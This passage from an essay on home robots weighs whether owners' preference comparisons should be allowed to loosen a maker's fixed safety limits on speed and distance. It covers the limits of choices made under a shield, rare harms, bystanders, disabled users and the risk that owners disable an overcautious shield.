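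Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces monotonicity, and they present the five layers as a framework, not a tested product. The human envelope comes closest to settling what an owner's comparisons may change. It lets the software learn the owner's preferred speed but keeps the speed cap fixed.

### What choices made under a shield cannot show

An owner's comparisons cannot show that the cap is too low, even if the owner always picks the fastest available trip, because the owner has seen only trips that the shield allowed.

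Suppose two owners have robots that may not exceed 0.6 metres per second. The first owner's reward is 5 points for each metre per second, at any speed. The second owner's reward is the same up to 0.6, but then falls by 20 points for each extra metre per second, because fast robots frighten this owner. At 1.2 metres per second, the first owner's reward would be 6 and the second owner's would be −9. Yet for any two speeds up to 0.6, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same answers from both owners, so even ten thousand such comparisons would not help the software tell them apart.

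If the software fits a straight line to the answers, the line alone will lead it to predict that both owners would love 1.2 metres per second. The quadruped's rate constant has the same problem, since it ended at 5, the top of its range. The user's answers favoured 5 over lower values, but they are no evidence about 6.

Owners also don't see the danger a shield prevents. If the policy commands 1.4 metres per second towards a toddler and the shield slows the robot in time, the owner sees a successful delivery. After a year of such deliveries, the shield may look unnecessary. The owner might notice the sudden braking and prefer smoother trips, which would usefully teach the policy to trigger the shield less often. But that preference is only about the braking, and the owner still hasn't seen what would have happened without the shield.

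Tightening a limit doesn't have this problem. An owner who prefers 0.4 metres per second to 0.6 has seen both speeds, and the robot can safely collect comparisons at any speed below the existing limit. To collect the missing data about looser limits, it would have to exceed the existing ones near people.

### The case for fixed limits

The argument against letting owners' comparisons change the maker's limits rests on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection: owners judge what they have seen, they rarely see the worst harms, bystanders have no say, and a learned limit is only as good as its data.

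Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, a software toolbox for learning from preferences, give the example of an exoskeleton user who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend trusting such suggestions less than comparisons between gaits the user has tried, and trusting labels such as "good" or "bad" least of all. A request to loosen a limit is likewise a suggestion about something the owner has not tried. The toolbox also requires an upper and lower bound on every setting, so whoever sets up the experiment decides what users can try.

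Prabhakar and Billard expect people to tolerate more risk as they become familiar with a robot, and want its safety filter to adjust to match. But familiarity comes mostly from trips on which nothing went wrong, so it does not fully show an owner how safe the robot is. After 300 harmless trips, an owner may feel completely at ease, though the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 100 trips.

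The maker sets its limits without having seen the home, so they may be too loose for a house where somebody has brittle bones and too strict for a flat with dry floors and narrow rooms. The owner can tighten limits that are too loose. Where they are too strict, the robot can measure what the maker had to guess, such as how hard it can brake on that floor. Suppose the rule is to keep 0.2 metres beyond the stopping distance, and the robot walks at 0.6 metres per second. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, the clearance is 0.38 metres. On a slippery floor where it brakes half as hard, the clearance is 0.56 metres.

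Nguyen and colleagues describe shields that work similarly, keeping a wider margin when a prediction of someone's hand movement is less certain. The rule stays fixed, but the distance depends on evidence about brakes and sensors, not on how quickly the owner wants tea.

**Owners rarely see the worst harms.** Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements a day. Most mistakes in a home would be trivial, so the owner would see many clumsy mistakes and hardly any severe ones.

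Suppose a faster setting scalds somebody once in 10,000 trips. At four trips a day, 86% of owners would go a year without a scald and could honestly report that the setting seemed fine. But 10,000 robots would cause about 1,460 scalds in that year, so a maker who records accidents could detect a danger that most owners would miss.

A maker who tries to rule out every rare harm, however, may end up with a robot like the quadruped that never reached its goal. This is a good objection to worst-case limits, but a fixed limit can be less strict. The maker can find a usable setting with paid testers, validate it, and freeze it. The first robots sold will probably be too cautious, since nobody yet has accident records from thousands of homes, but the maker can relax the limit in a later update if such records justify it. Tsai and colleagues would have evaluators count unnecessary refusals separately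 from unsafe failures, which would help here because a robot couldn't earn a good safety score by doing nothing.

Only the owner answers the comparisons the robot learns from, but the robot may also scald a bystander, such as a visiting grandchild. An adult can accept the risk of living with a fast-moving robot, but that decision doesn't cover the grandchild.

A fixed safety distance does not suit a disabled person who lives alone, bears the whole risk, and depends on the robot for every drink. If the robot must keep the mug 0.4 metres away from them, it cannot hand it over. An able-bodied owner can walk to the kitchen instead, so the same limit restricts the disabled owner far more. Exoskeleton users already accept some bad trials for their own benefit, and it is hard to see why this person should have less choice.

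Still, comparisons are a poor way to make that choice. This owner would learn almost nothing about the chance of a scald from thirty harmless trips, and someone who can't move away quickly may suffer a worse one. The maker would do better to test a second range that allows close contact, state the measured risk, and let the owner deliberately switch that range on. The robot could then use comparisons to choose a speed and distance within it. Under European law, the maker would be expected to have assessed the range beforehand anyway.

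The exception should be narrow. Tsai and colleagues say that permission to change one restriction should not weaken unrelated ones, so a setting for handing over drinks shouldn't raise the speed limit in the hall. The exception should also lapse when a carer or visitor comes in, so the robot must be able to notice them reliably. If it can't, the maker has to decide how much risk to other people the owner's independence justifies, which preference data can't settle.

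**The safety of a learned limit depends on the quality of its data.** The data may include mistaken taps, answers from a child who picked up the phone, and choices from a week when the owner was in a hurry. If preferences can loosen a safety margin, any of these can let the robot approach people faster. When preferences can only tighten the limits, such data can still make the robot slow or leave it stuck, but it can't take the robot past the maker's limits.

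A fixed limit, for its part, works only while the owner leaves it on. Prabhakar and Billard argue that overcautious robots frustrate risk-tolerant people, who then stop using them. An owner could also cover a sensor, steer the robot by remote control, or buy a less careful model. Suppose a strict limit halves the risk of each trip, but a trip with the shield disabled is ten times as risky as one under the more relaxed limit. If s is the share of trips on which owners disable the shield, the strict limit does more harm overall when

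0.5 × (1 − s) + 10 × s > 1

which happens once s exceeds about 5%. The figures are invented, and Prabhakar and Billard offer an argument without an experiment, so nobody can say from this how often owners would really do it. But the calculation gives makers a reason to avoid limits that are stricter than the evidence requires, and to make the shield hard to disable. They should also record how often people try, since many attempts in one kind of home may mean that the limit is wrong there.
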